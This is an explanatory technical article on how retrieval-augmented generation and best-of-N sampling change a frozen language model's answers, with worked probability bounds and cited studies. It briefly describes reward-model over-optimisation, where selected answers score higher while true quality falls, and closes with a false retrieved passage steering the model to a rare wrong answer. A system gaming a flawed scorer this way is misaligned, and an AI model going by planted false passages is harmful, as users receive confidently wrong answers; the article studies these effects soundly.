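# Retrieval-augmented generation and selection among samples: how each changes what a frozen language model says

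## The output distribution and two ways to change it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and best-of-N sampling change the answers a user gets from a language model without retraining it. In RAG, a search system fetches text relevant to the question and adds it to the model's input before the model answers. In best-of-N sampling, the model answers the unchanged input N times, a scoring program ranks the answers, and the user sees only the top one. The model is called frozen because neither method changes its weights. Each method's effect is to change how likely the user is to get each answer.

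### From next tokens to whole answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The system picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, until it picks the token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output follows by multiplication. With $x$ for the input and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the output $y$,

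$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make an output with probability 0.36. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each give less than 0.00003, so the probability of any exact wording is usually tiny. For a question with a short answer, the useful quantity is the total probability of all the wordings that end in that answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, write the probability of answer $a$ as the sum of $p(y\mid x)$ over every output $y$ with $A(y)=a$, where $A(y)$ is the final answer in $y$. The output distribution is the full set of these probabilities, one for every possible answer to a given input $x$. A system built on top of a model also has an output distribution, which may differ from the model's.

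Most systems adjust the probabilities before choosing a token. The oldest adjustment is temperature, which divides every logit by a number $\tau$ before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. At $\tau=0.5$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1.

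A lower temperature sharpens the distribution over each next token, which can make the most probable whole answer less probable. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution over whole answers. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) also demonstrates the difference with strings of two tokens. Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 0.4, after which only one second token is possible, or *b* with probability 0.6, after which three are equally likely. The single string that starts with *a* has probability 0.4, and each of the three that start with *b* has 0.2. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole strings would raise the *a* string to 0.57. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales the first-token probabilities without taking the second token into account, which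 lowers the *a* string to 0.31.

The other common adjustment is truncation, which removes unlikely tokens. About a dozen rules are in use. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* that nearly all of them sort the vocabulary by probability, keep the first $K$ tokens, and divide each kept token's probability by the kept total, $Z_K$. Token $i$ therefore gets $p_{(i)}/Z_K$ if it is kept and zero otherwise. The rules differ in how they set $K$. Top-k fixes it in advance. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, takes the smallest $K$ for which $Z_K$ reaches a threshold $p$, and min-p keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.

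*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the nucleus rule to keep improbable tokens from being sampled. In the models of the time, tens of thousands of these tokens together held enough probability to derail a text, and unadjusted sampling from GPT-2 drifted into gibberish. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopaedia articles through five open models and counted how often the writer's actual next token fell outside the cut. Top-k with $k=10$ excluded about 18% of the writers' tokens, and top-p with $p=0.9$ excluded about 8%. Temperature excludes no tokens, because it can shrink a probability but never makes it zero. If every wording of an answer needs a token that the rule has cut, a system will never produce that answer, however many samples it draws.

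Some current models don't let users change any of these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that Anthropic model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k values in a request. An error message posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a GPT-5 model rejecting any temperature other than 1. It is therefore simplest to treat the sampling settings as part of the starting point. The base distribution is the frozen model's output distribution for the question alone, at whatever settings are in force, with no retrieved text and no selection among samples.

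In an invented example, a question's correct answer, A, has a base probability of 0.02, and a popular wrong answer, B, has 0.70. Other wrong answers share the remaining 0.28, including D, at one in a million.

### The two interventions

RAG replaces $p(y\mid x)$ with $p(y\mid x,d)$, where the passage $d$ is a piece of retrieved text, or several in a row, placed in the input. The weights and the sampling procedure stay the same, but every factor in the product above now also depends on $d$. The probability of any token at any step may therefore go up or down, even that of a token that appears nowhere in the passage.

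Selection keeps $p(y\mid x)$. The system draws $y_1,\dots,y_N$ independently from it and returns one of them by some rule. In best-of-N the rule is to return the draw with the highest score,

$$y_{k^*},\qquad k^*=\arg\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,N\}} r(x,y_k),$$

where $r$ is the scorer. A scorer can be a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences), a verifier that checks solutions, a test suite for code, or another language model acting as judge.

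Selection among samples changes the distribution of what the user receives without changing the model's own distribution. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. A model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the scorer rates the second higher. The system returns the first only if all $N$ draws produce it, which happens with probability $1/2^N$. With four draws, the probability of returning the second rises from 0.5 to about 0.94.

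The usual measure of such a shift is the KL divergence. For a new distribution $q$ and an old one $p$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)},$$

in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is to base 2. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ puts weight on things that $p$ made rare. In the two-outcome example with four draws it comes to about 0.46 nats. Theorists have bounded how far N draws can move a distribution in this sense, and the limit grows slowly with N. The formula applies just as well to RAG, with $p(y\mid x,d)$ in the place of $q$.

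Selection also depends on coverage, which is the total probability the base distribution gives to good answers. If coverage is $c$, a good answer turns up about once in every $1/c$ draws.

### One pipeline of each kind

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard RAG pipeline. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that gave the method its name, and the figures below come from that system.

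1. Build the index. Software cuts a document collection into chunks, and a neural network called an encoder turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. Lewis and colleagues cut the whole of Wikipedia, as it stood in December 2018, into 21 million chunks of 100 words.
2. Encode the query. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector of the same kind.
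3. Fetch the top passages. A search finds the $k$ chunks whose vectors best match the question's. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten during training.
4. Write the prompt. The system joins the passages and the question into a single input, and the model generates its answer from that.

The first step takes some judgment about chunk length. Wu and colleagues suggest about 128 tokens for question answering and 512 for summarising. Very short chunks are ambiguous (their example is "apple", which could mean the fruit or the company), while long ones take a lot of computation to encode. Steps two and three can also be done without neural networks. BM25, an older ranking method still widely used in search engines, matches the words of the query against the words of the documents.

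Step four makes this a method for frozen models. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) therefore classifies RAG as a method that acts on the input. Wu and colleagues also list designs that mix retrieved information into the model's logits, internal states or weights. When the passages go in the input, a system can either join them all into one prompt or run the model once per passage and average the resulting probabilities, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Distributed Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enhancing Language Model Performance*.

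The best-of-N pipeline is shorter. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to get better summaries of Reddit posts. They gave a post to a model already fine-tuned for summarising and sampled N summaries at a temperature of 0.7, with N as high as 512. A reward model then scored each summary, and the system returned the one with the highest score. To build the reward model, they paid people to compare pairs of summaries and trained a network so that the difference between two summaries' scores estimates the log odds that a person would prefer the first. The sampling temperature has to be above zero, because at zero all N summaries would be the same.

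Self-consistency is selection without a scorer. The system samples N outputs, reads off the final answer of each, and returns the answer that occurs most often:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{A(y_i)=a\}.$$

It needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

### Origins

Lewis and colleagues coined the term RAG in 2020. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) places it beside REALM, which brought retrieval into pretraining the same year, and Fusion-in-Decoder, which followed in 2021. The original RAG model was not frozen. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned the generator and the query encoder together, and kept only the document encoder and its index fixed. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model gave the exact reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best system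 they tested that answered from its weights alone. Stiennon and colleagues described best-of-N in an appendix, as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning that requires no training. A year later Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, made it central to question answering. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web through Bing, quote from the pages it found and write an answer with references, then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one a reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. For reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was 58%. WebGPT combined retrieval and selection, which makes the 68% slightly harder to interpret. Each of the 64 attempts could browse different pages, so selecting an answer also meant selecting its sources. Nakano and colleagues suggest this as one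 reason the method did so well.

### Faithfulness, accuracy and closeness to the base distribution

Faithfulness means that an answer agrees with the text supplied to the model, whether or not that text is true. Factual accuracy means that the answer agrees with the facts. If a passage wrongly gives B as the answer to the invented question, a model that replies B is faithful but inaccurate, while the correct reply, A, would be unfaithful.

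Papers use these words inconsistently. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries for "accuracy", but told them to judge whether the facts in the summary matched the post, which is faithfulness. Lewis and colleagues asked evaluators about "factuality" and defined it as support from trusted external sources, which is much closer to factual accuracy. Nakano and colleagues wanted their labellers to judge factual accuracy without researching each question independently, so they had the model collect references. The labellers could most directly check whether the references supported the answer. That support is a reasonable stand-in for truth when the sources are good.

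Even in ordinary data, where nobody is trying to mislead anyone, a statement can be true without being supported by the supplied text. Stiennon and colleagues were surprised to find that their labellers often preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. They looked at 20 cases where the preference was strong, and in 10 of them the reference summary contained information absent from the article. This looked like fabrication to the labellers, but it may well have been true, since the summaries came from highlights on the news sites themselves. In retrieval, Lewis and colleagues' model correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Some of those answers presumably came from parametric knowledge, which a model can recall from its weights without being shown a text, and some from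 passages that held clues without stating the answer.

Closeness to the base distribution is a property of the whole distribution rather than of any single answer. Beirami and colleagues give the common reason for wanting it, which is that a small KL divergence implies that the system keeps most of the original model's abilities. Stiennon and colleagues penalised KL divergence in their reinforcement learning for a second reason, which is that a reward model's scores are less reliable on text unlike its training data. When they optimised harder against an early reward model, people at first liked the summaries more and then liked them less, until the scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is over-optimisation, in which the scorer's score rises while the true quality of the chosen answers falls. Staying close to the base distribution guards against over-optimisation but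 does not improve accuracy where the base distribution is wrong. For example, on the invented question, a system with a KL divergence of zero still answers B 70% of the time.

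## Theory: what selecting among samples can and cannot do

A system that samples N answers from a model and returns one of them can only return something the model has written. How much this limits the system depends on N, the base distribution and the scorer. For best-of-N, a short calculation gives the exact distribution of the returned answer, and the method's limits follow from that distribution.

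### The best-of-N distribution

Take any answer $y$. Let $F(y)$ be the base probability that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the base probability that it scores strictly lower. The draws are independent, so all $N$ of them score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$, and all of them score strictly lower with probability $F^-(y)^N$. Subtracting leaves the probability that the best score in the batch is exactly the score of $y$. If no two answers have the same score, the system then returns $y$, and the distribution of its output is the one that Beirami and colleagues derive:

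$$q_N(y\mid x)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N.$$

If some answers do tie, the formula gives the probability of the tied group as a whole.

In one of their examples, three answers, ordered from worst to best, have base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With four draws, the formula gives 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344. The worst answer becomes very unlikely, the middle one's probability barely changes, and the best becomes 3.4 times as likely.

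It could not have become more than four times as likely. Factoring the formula shows why:

$$F^N-(F^-)^N=(F-F^-)\left(F^{N-1}+F^{N-2}F^-+\dots+(F^-)^{N-1}\right)\le N\,p(y\mid x).$$

Here $F-F^-$ is the base probability of $y$, and the bracketed sum has N terms, each at most 1. So best-of-N makes an answer at most N times as likely, however good or bad the scorer is. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) bases part of its analysis of faulty scorers on this limit.

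A similar limit applies to any set of answers, such as all the correct ones or all those that break some rule. If the set has base probability $p$, the system can return a member only if at least one of the N draws is a member, so the probability of returning one is at most $1-(1-p)^N$. If all N draws are members, the system must return one, so the probability is also at least $p^N$. As N grows, the lower bound falls much faster than the upper bound rises. With 16 draws and a perfect scorer, a model that breaks a rule in half its answers could break it only about once in 65,000 answers. With the same 16 draws, a model that gives a correct answer once in 1,000 tries would still give one less than 2% of the time. Both bounds hold for any way of choosing among independent draws, including voting.

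### Why the number of samples is what binds

Since N multiplies the base probability, selection cannot raise an answer's probability from zero. But language models seldom give an answer a probability of exactly zero, because the softmax gives every token some probability. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains this by treating the softmax as the solution to an optimisation problem that includes a bonus for entropy, or spread. As a token's probability approaches zero, the gain per unit of added probability grows without limit, so the optimum gives every token some probability. Replacing the entropy term with a quadratic penalty allows exact zeros, as do truncation rules such as top-p.

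Without truncation, then, "the model can't say this" nearly always means that getting the answer would take too many samples. Answer D in the invented question has a base probability of one in a million, so someone would need about 693,000 draws for an even chance of seeing it at least once.

Each doubling of N can at most double an answer's probability, a gain of one bit, so 64 draws can add at most six bits. Answer A, at a probability of 0.02, is 5.6 bits short of certainty, and D is about 20 bits short.

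### The invented question with a perfect scorer

Suppose the scorer gives 1 to the correct answer, A, and 0 to everything else, and the system breaks ties at random. The system then returns A whenever A is among the $N$ draws, which happens with probability $1-0.98^N$. The remaining probability, $0.98^N$, goes to the wrong answers in their original proportions.

| N | A (correct) | B (popular, wrong) | Most that D could reach with any scorer | KL from base, nats | General upper bound on KL, nats |
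|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.000004 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.000016 | 0.51 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.000064 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.000256 | 3.85 | 4.55 |

Even with a perfect scorer, the user is more likely to get B than A at N = 16. Getting A 95% of the time takes 149 samples.

Instead of fixing N in advance, a system can draw until an answer scores above a threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that this divides the base probability of every passing answer by $w$, the total base probability of passing, and takes $1/w$ draws on average. On the invented question, it would return A every time, after an average of 50 draws. The N-fold limit doesn't apply because N isn't fixed, but the number of draws still depends on coverage, and would average a million if only D could pass.

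Majority voting, by contrast, does worse with more samples. B wins an outright majority with probability 0.93 with 16 draws and above 0.999 with 64. More samples make the vote a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which here is wrong. Over a set of questions, the accuracy of voting therefore approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. The chance that at least one sample is correct keeps rising, and they call the difference between that chance and voting accuracy the identifiability gap. It reflects questions that the model sometimes answers correctly but majority voting gets wrong.

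Bay and Yearick also warn against applying $1-(1-p)^N$ to a probability averaged over questions. Suppose that one question has a correct-answer probability of 0.19 and another 0.01, for an average of 0.10. With $p = 0.10$, the formula predicts an 81% chance that 16 draws will include a correct answer. The true average over the two questions is 56%, because the easy question gains little from the later draws and the hard one needs many more. Bay and Yearick prove that any spread in difficulty lowers the true average below the formula's prediction.

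### How far N draws can move the distribution

The last column of the table comes from the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_N\,\|\,p)\le\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For years, papers on best-of-N, starting with one by Stiennon and colleagues, gave the right-hand side as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound.

The proof is easiest to follow as a picture. Lay the answers end to end along a line from 0 to 1, in order of score, and give each a stretch as long as its base probability. Sampling an answer is then the same as picking a random point on the line and seeing whose stretch it lands in, and best-of-N amounts to picking N points and keeping the one furthest to the right. The rightmost of N uniform points has density $Nv^{N-1}$ at position $v$, so its KL divergence from a single uniform point is

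$$\int_0^1 Nv^{N-1}\log\left(Nv^{N-1}\right)dv=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

However, the user sees only the answer, not where in its stretch the point fell. Merging outcomes in this way can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so the formula is an upper bound.

The bound is close to exact when the N draws are unlikely to include any answer twice. If no answer has a base probability above $\delta$, the bound overshoots by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. It therefore works well for long texts, where every exact wording is rare, but it can be far too high for short answers. With two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the bound is 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and keeps growing with N. On the invented question, the divergence at N = 16 is 0.51 nats against a bound of 1.84. It can never exceed log 50, or 3.91 nats, the value it reaches when the system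 always returns A. Beirami and colleagues found a similar gap in a real model, Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. When they asked it for the capital of France, the bound was already far too high at around 20 samples.

Published plots of score against KL divergence that used the formula therefore made best-of-N look worse than it was, because they overstated its divergence at each score.

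The win rate is the probability that the chosen answer beats a fresh single draw from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win. It is also bounded, at $N/(N+1)$. We can see this by drawing $N+1$ answers and setting one aside at random as the opponent. If there are no ties, the opponent is the best of the $N+1$ with probability $1/(N+1)$, and then none of the others can beat it. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few draws. An answer chosen from four draws can win 80% of the time, and going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the bound only from 99.0% to 99.9%.

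This ceiling applies whoever judges the comparison, so it gives a rough test of a scorer. For N = 64 it is 98%, well above the 68% that Nakano and colleagues measured for WebGPT. Some of the shortfall probably comes from people disagreeing with one another, and some from the reward model's scores not matching people's preferences.

### Tilting, and selection that approximates it

Best-of-N is one way of trading closeness to the base distribution for a higher score. The best possible trade has a known form, called the tilted distribution:

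$$q_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,e^{r(x,z)/\beta}}.$$

Tilting multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A small $\beta$ strongly favours high scores, and a large one leaves the base distribution almost unchanged. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that among all distributions within a given KL divergence of the base, the tilted distribution alone has the highest expected score. It also shows that any method that gets nearly the same expected score within the same KL limit must produce nearly the same distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also aims at the tilted distribution, but does so by changing the model's weights.

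On the invented question, best-of-N matches the target exactly. The perfect scorer gives only two scores, so tilting and best-of-N both raise the probability of A and reduce the probabilities of all the wrong answers by the same factor. Tilting with $\beta$ at about 0.34 gives the same distribution as best-of-16. With three or more score levels, the two methods generally give different distributions, because tilting uses the size of the scores while best-of-N uses only their order. Doubling every score, for example, changes the tilted distribution but not the best-of-N distribution.

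The difference may not matter much in practice. Beirami and colleagues computed both distributions for their three-answer example, with win rate as the quantity to maximise. The distributions could look quite different, but they gave almost the same win rate for the same KL divergence. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with $N=e^{\Delta}$ approaches the tilted distribution with KL divergence $\Delta$ as outputs get longer. Their proof assumes that the model draws each token independently and that a text's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Neither assumption holds for a language model, so the theorem suggests why best-of-N works as well as it does but doesn't guarantee it.

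*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a version that can approach the tilted distribution without these assumptions. The system draws $n$ answers as before, but picks among them at random, giving answer $i$ the probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{r(x,y_j)/\lambda}}.$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as $\lambda$ grows, it becomes a random pick, which returns the base distribution. For any fixed $\lambda$ above zero, the output approaches the tilted distribution with $\beta=\lambda$ as $n$ grows, and the KL divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\lambda)/n$. Plain best-of-N does not settle on such a distribution, because its output keeps moving towards the single top-scoring answer as $n$ grows.

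For the invented question, setting $\lambda$ to 0.34 makes the target probability for A 0.28. Soft selection gives A a probability of 0.16 with 16 draws and 0.24 with 64, and more draws bring it closer to 0.28. Ordinary best-of-N reaches 0.28 with 16 draws. Soft selection therefore needs more samples for the same gain, but it lets the user set how far the distribution moves separately from how much computing to use.

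### Selecting block by block

All these limits apply when the system chooses among complete answers. It can also build an answer in blocks of, say, 16 tokens, sampling $N$ candidates for each block and keeping the best before it continues. The $N$-fold limit then applies to each block, and the limits multiply, so an answer of $K$ blocks can become up to $N^K$ times as likely.

Suppose D is five blocks long and its one-in-a-million probability is spread evenly, so that each block has a probability of 0.063 given the blocks before it. With 16 samples per block and a scorer that always ranks the next block of D first, each block is selected with probability $1-(1-0.063)^{16}$, or about 0.65, and all of D is produced with probability 0.11. Choosing among 16 complete answers uses the same number of generated tokens but produces D with probability at most 0.000016. The gain depends on the even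 spread. If all of D's improbability came from a single block, such as one containing an unlikely name, choosing by blocks would do no better than choosing among complete answers.

The KL bound loosens in the same way. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most $[\log N-(N-1)/N]$ times the expected number of blocks. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives approximate values of this bound for dialogue prompts and blocks of 16 tokens, from 2.87 nats at N = 2 to 27.7 at N = 16. The bound for choosing among 16 complete answers is 1.84 nats. The true divergences may be much lower.

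*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares selecting among complete sequences with selecting one symbol at a time. It uses an artificial source that emits $m$ independent symbols, and a sequence's score is the average of its symbols' scores. Nearly all long sequences score close to the mean, so finding one that beats the mean by $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $e^{2m\epsilon^2}$ complete samples. A gain of 0.2 takes about 3,000 samples for sequences of 100 symbols and about 9 million for 200. If the system selects one symbol at a time, and each symbol scores 0 or 1 with equal chance, two samples per symbol are enough for that gain at any length.

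Block-by-block selection, though, requires running the scorer many times per answer and scoring unfinished text, ideally by predicting how good the finished answer will be. A poor prediction early on can rule out every good answer that starts differently.

### Imperfect scorers and the value of coverage

None of the limits so far depends on whether the scorer is right. To ask how good the chosen answers are, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give every answer a true quality $r^*$, which the system cannot see, alongside the score $\hat r$, which it can. They measure the scorer's error by $\varepsilon^2$, the average of $(\hat r-r^*)^2$ over answers drawn from the base distribution. Then they compare the system with some better distribution $\pi^*$ that it might hope to match, and measure coverage by the coefficient

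$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right].$$

If $\pi^*$ always answers A, then $C=1/0.02=50$. A high coefficient means poor coverage.

Their lower bound applies to every method that works by sampling from the model and consulting the scorer. For each such method, there are cases where its expected quality is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ below that of $\pi^*$. With a coefficient $C$ of 50 and a typical error $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall in those cases is at least about 0.18, however many samples the method draws.

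Coverage matters here because $\varepsilon^2$ weights each answer's squared error by how often the model writes that answer. A scorer could judge every other answer perfectly, mark A down by 0.71, and still have an average squared error of only 0.01, because A makes up just 2% of the average. An error on D as large as the whole scale would add only one millionth to the average.

Best-of-N can magnify exactly these errors. By the N-fold limit, the average squared error over the answers it returns may be up to N times the average over base answers, so the typical error may grow from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. Huang and colleagues show that, once N is large enough compared with $C$, the shortfall is at most a constant times

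$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N$$

for qualities between 0 and 1. The first term is the risk of drawing too few good answers, and falls as N grows. The term $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ is the risk of choosing a badly overrated answer, and rises.

They also construct cases in which the shortfall grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, so a sharper proof could not remove that term. Knowing a scorer's average error is therefore not enough to guarantee that best-of-N will keep performing well as N grows. Results from a flawed scorer can still improve with more samples. If it exaggerates all its scores but still ranks A first, best-of-N will return A more and more often.

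With the best choice of N, the guarantee for best-of-N shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the lower bound shrinks as $\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The gap closes when the largest ratio of an answer's probability under $\pi^*$ to its base probability is close to the average ratio. This holds on the invented question, where the ratio for A is 50 and no other answer matters. For long free-form texts, Huang and colleagues expect the largest ratio to be far bigger than the average.

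Their own method, inference-time pessimism, multiplies the base probabilities by $\max(0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta)$, where $\lambda$ is set so that the new probabilities sum to one. Because the weight rises linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as in tilting, a few extreme scores cannot dominate. The method matches the lower bound up to a constant, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. But the right $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a user will rarely know.

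#### When more samples help and when they hurt

These worst-case results don't show whether a particular scorer will help or hurt. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, address this for questions with definite right answers. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct sample outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two helps if the scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time. At large N, only the upper tails of the correct and incorrect samples' scores matter.

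If both sets follow bell curves, the wider curve eventually wins, even if its average is lower. Let the correct answers have mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and the incorrect ones $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. When $\mu_c>\mu_w$ but $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. The two top scores draw level at roughly

$$N^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

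Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the incorrect answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 samples; at 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. A modest change in the scorer can therefore determine whether anyone notices the problem. The formula is a leading-order estimate of where the top scores meet, and accuracy may peak at a different N. Even when the correct answers' scores vary more, an imperfect scorer slows improvement. Yano and colleagues find that the failure rate then falls roughly as a power of N, whereas with a perfect scorer it would fall exponentially.

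Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the distribution of scores to decide how strongly to favor high-scoring answers. They call the distribution heavy-tailed when many of the model's answers score close to the maximum, and light-tailed when few do. In their analysis, the exponential weights of soft best-of-N suit light tails, where the rare high scores are worth pursuing. The linear weights of Huang and colleagues suit heavy tails, where errors near the top of the scale do more damage. Their method estimates the tail from each question's samples and adjusts the weights to match.

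#### A different verdict under win rate

Sriraman and Block dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is second-rate. They point out that multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but has no effect on which answer best-of-N picks. Most reward models also learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, so it is doubtful whether a true numerical quality exists at all. They therefore judge a method by its win rate, and measure the scorer's error by $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, the share of pairs of base answers that it puts in the wrong order (with half weight where only one side sees a tie). For coverage they use

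$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|p)=\sum_y\max\left(0,\ \pi^*(y\mid x)-M\,p(y\mid x)\right),$$

which is the part of $\pi^*$ that lies out of reach if no answer can become more than M times as likely. For a $\pi^*$ that always answers A, it is 0.68 at M = 16 and zero from M = 50 upwards.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the win rate of best-of-N is then at most $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_N(\pi^*\|p)$ below that of $\pi^*$. They also prove that no other method based on sampling and scoring can guarantee a much better win rate than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. This lower bound assumes that every individual answer has probability zero, an idealisation that fits essays better than one-word replies. They also show that inference-time pessimism can have a far lower win rate than the best available method.

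The two results differ because the measures treat rare answers differently. In Huang and colleagues' hard cases, the model seldom gives the answers whose true quality differs greatly from their score. Win rate counts a narrow win and an enormous one the same, so these cases barely affect it. Win rate seems the fairer measure for choosing the nicer of several summaries. When the aim is to avoid a rare answer that would do serious harm, the size of the loss matters, so the earlier, less favourable result is the relevant one.

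Over-optimisation remains under either measure, since $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ also grows with N. To limit this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top $N/M$ by score. As N grows, the output approaches a distribution in which no answer is more than M times as likely as in the base, so extra samples no longer add to the risk. The cap also limits how much a scorer can help. On the invented question with M = 16, the probability of A settles at 0.32 however many samples the system draws, even with a perfect scorer. With M = 50 it would approach 1, but choosing 50 requires knowing that A's base probability is about 0.02.

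## Theory: what adding retrieved text can and cannot do

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, because it chooses among N samples from the base distribution. Retrieval replaces the base distribution with another one, so a single passage can turn a one-in-a-million answer into the usual answer, which may or may not help the user, depending on the passage.

### The RAG mixture

A search may return any of several passages for a question, so the system's output distribution is an average over them:

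$$p_{\mathrm{RAG}}(y\mid x)=\sum_d p(d\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,d).$$

Here $p(d\mid x)$ is the weight the retriever gives to passage $d$, and $p(y\mid x,d)$ is the model's probability of producing $y$ when given $x$ and $d$. Liu and colleagues derive the formula from the law of total probability and set the weights by applying a softmax to the passages' relevance scores. If the system joins all its passages into one prompt, $d$ stands for the whole list. If the search always returns the same list for a given $x$, the sum then has only one term.

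Lewis and colleagues built two versions. RAG-Sequence averages the probabilities of whole outputs, as in the formula. RAG-Token averages the next-token probabilities at every step, so one output can combine several passages. In one example, RAG-Token wrote a quiz question about the author of *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. A different passage dominated at the start of each title, and after a title's first word neither passage mattered much. A version of the model without retrieval could finish the first title when given "The Sun". A passage can therefore change a whole answer by changing the probability of one or two tokens.

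On the invented question, suppose the search finds a passage stating the correct answer, A, 80% of the time, and that this passage raises A's probability from 0.02 to 0.95. Suppose also that the model keeps to its base distribution when the search fails. Then A's probability is

$$0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.02=0.764.$$

Best-of-N with a perfect scorer needs 72 samples to match retrieval's average probability of 0.764. But many search systems return the same passages every time for the same question, so for any one question A's probability is either 0.95 or 0.02, and asking again does not help. Best-of-72 has the same 76% chance of producing A on every attempt.

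Now suppose the search returns a false passage that names D, and the model then gives D a probability of 0.95. D's base probability is one in a million. Even with a scorer that always ranks D first, best-of-N would need about three million samples to return D 95% of the time.

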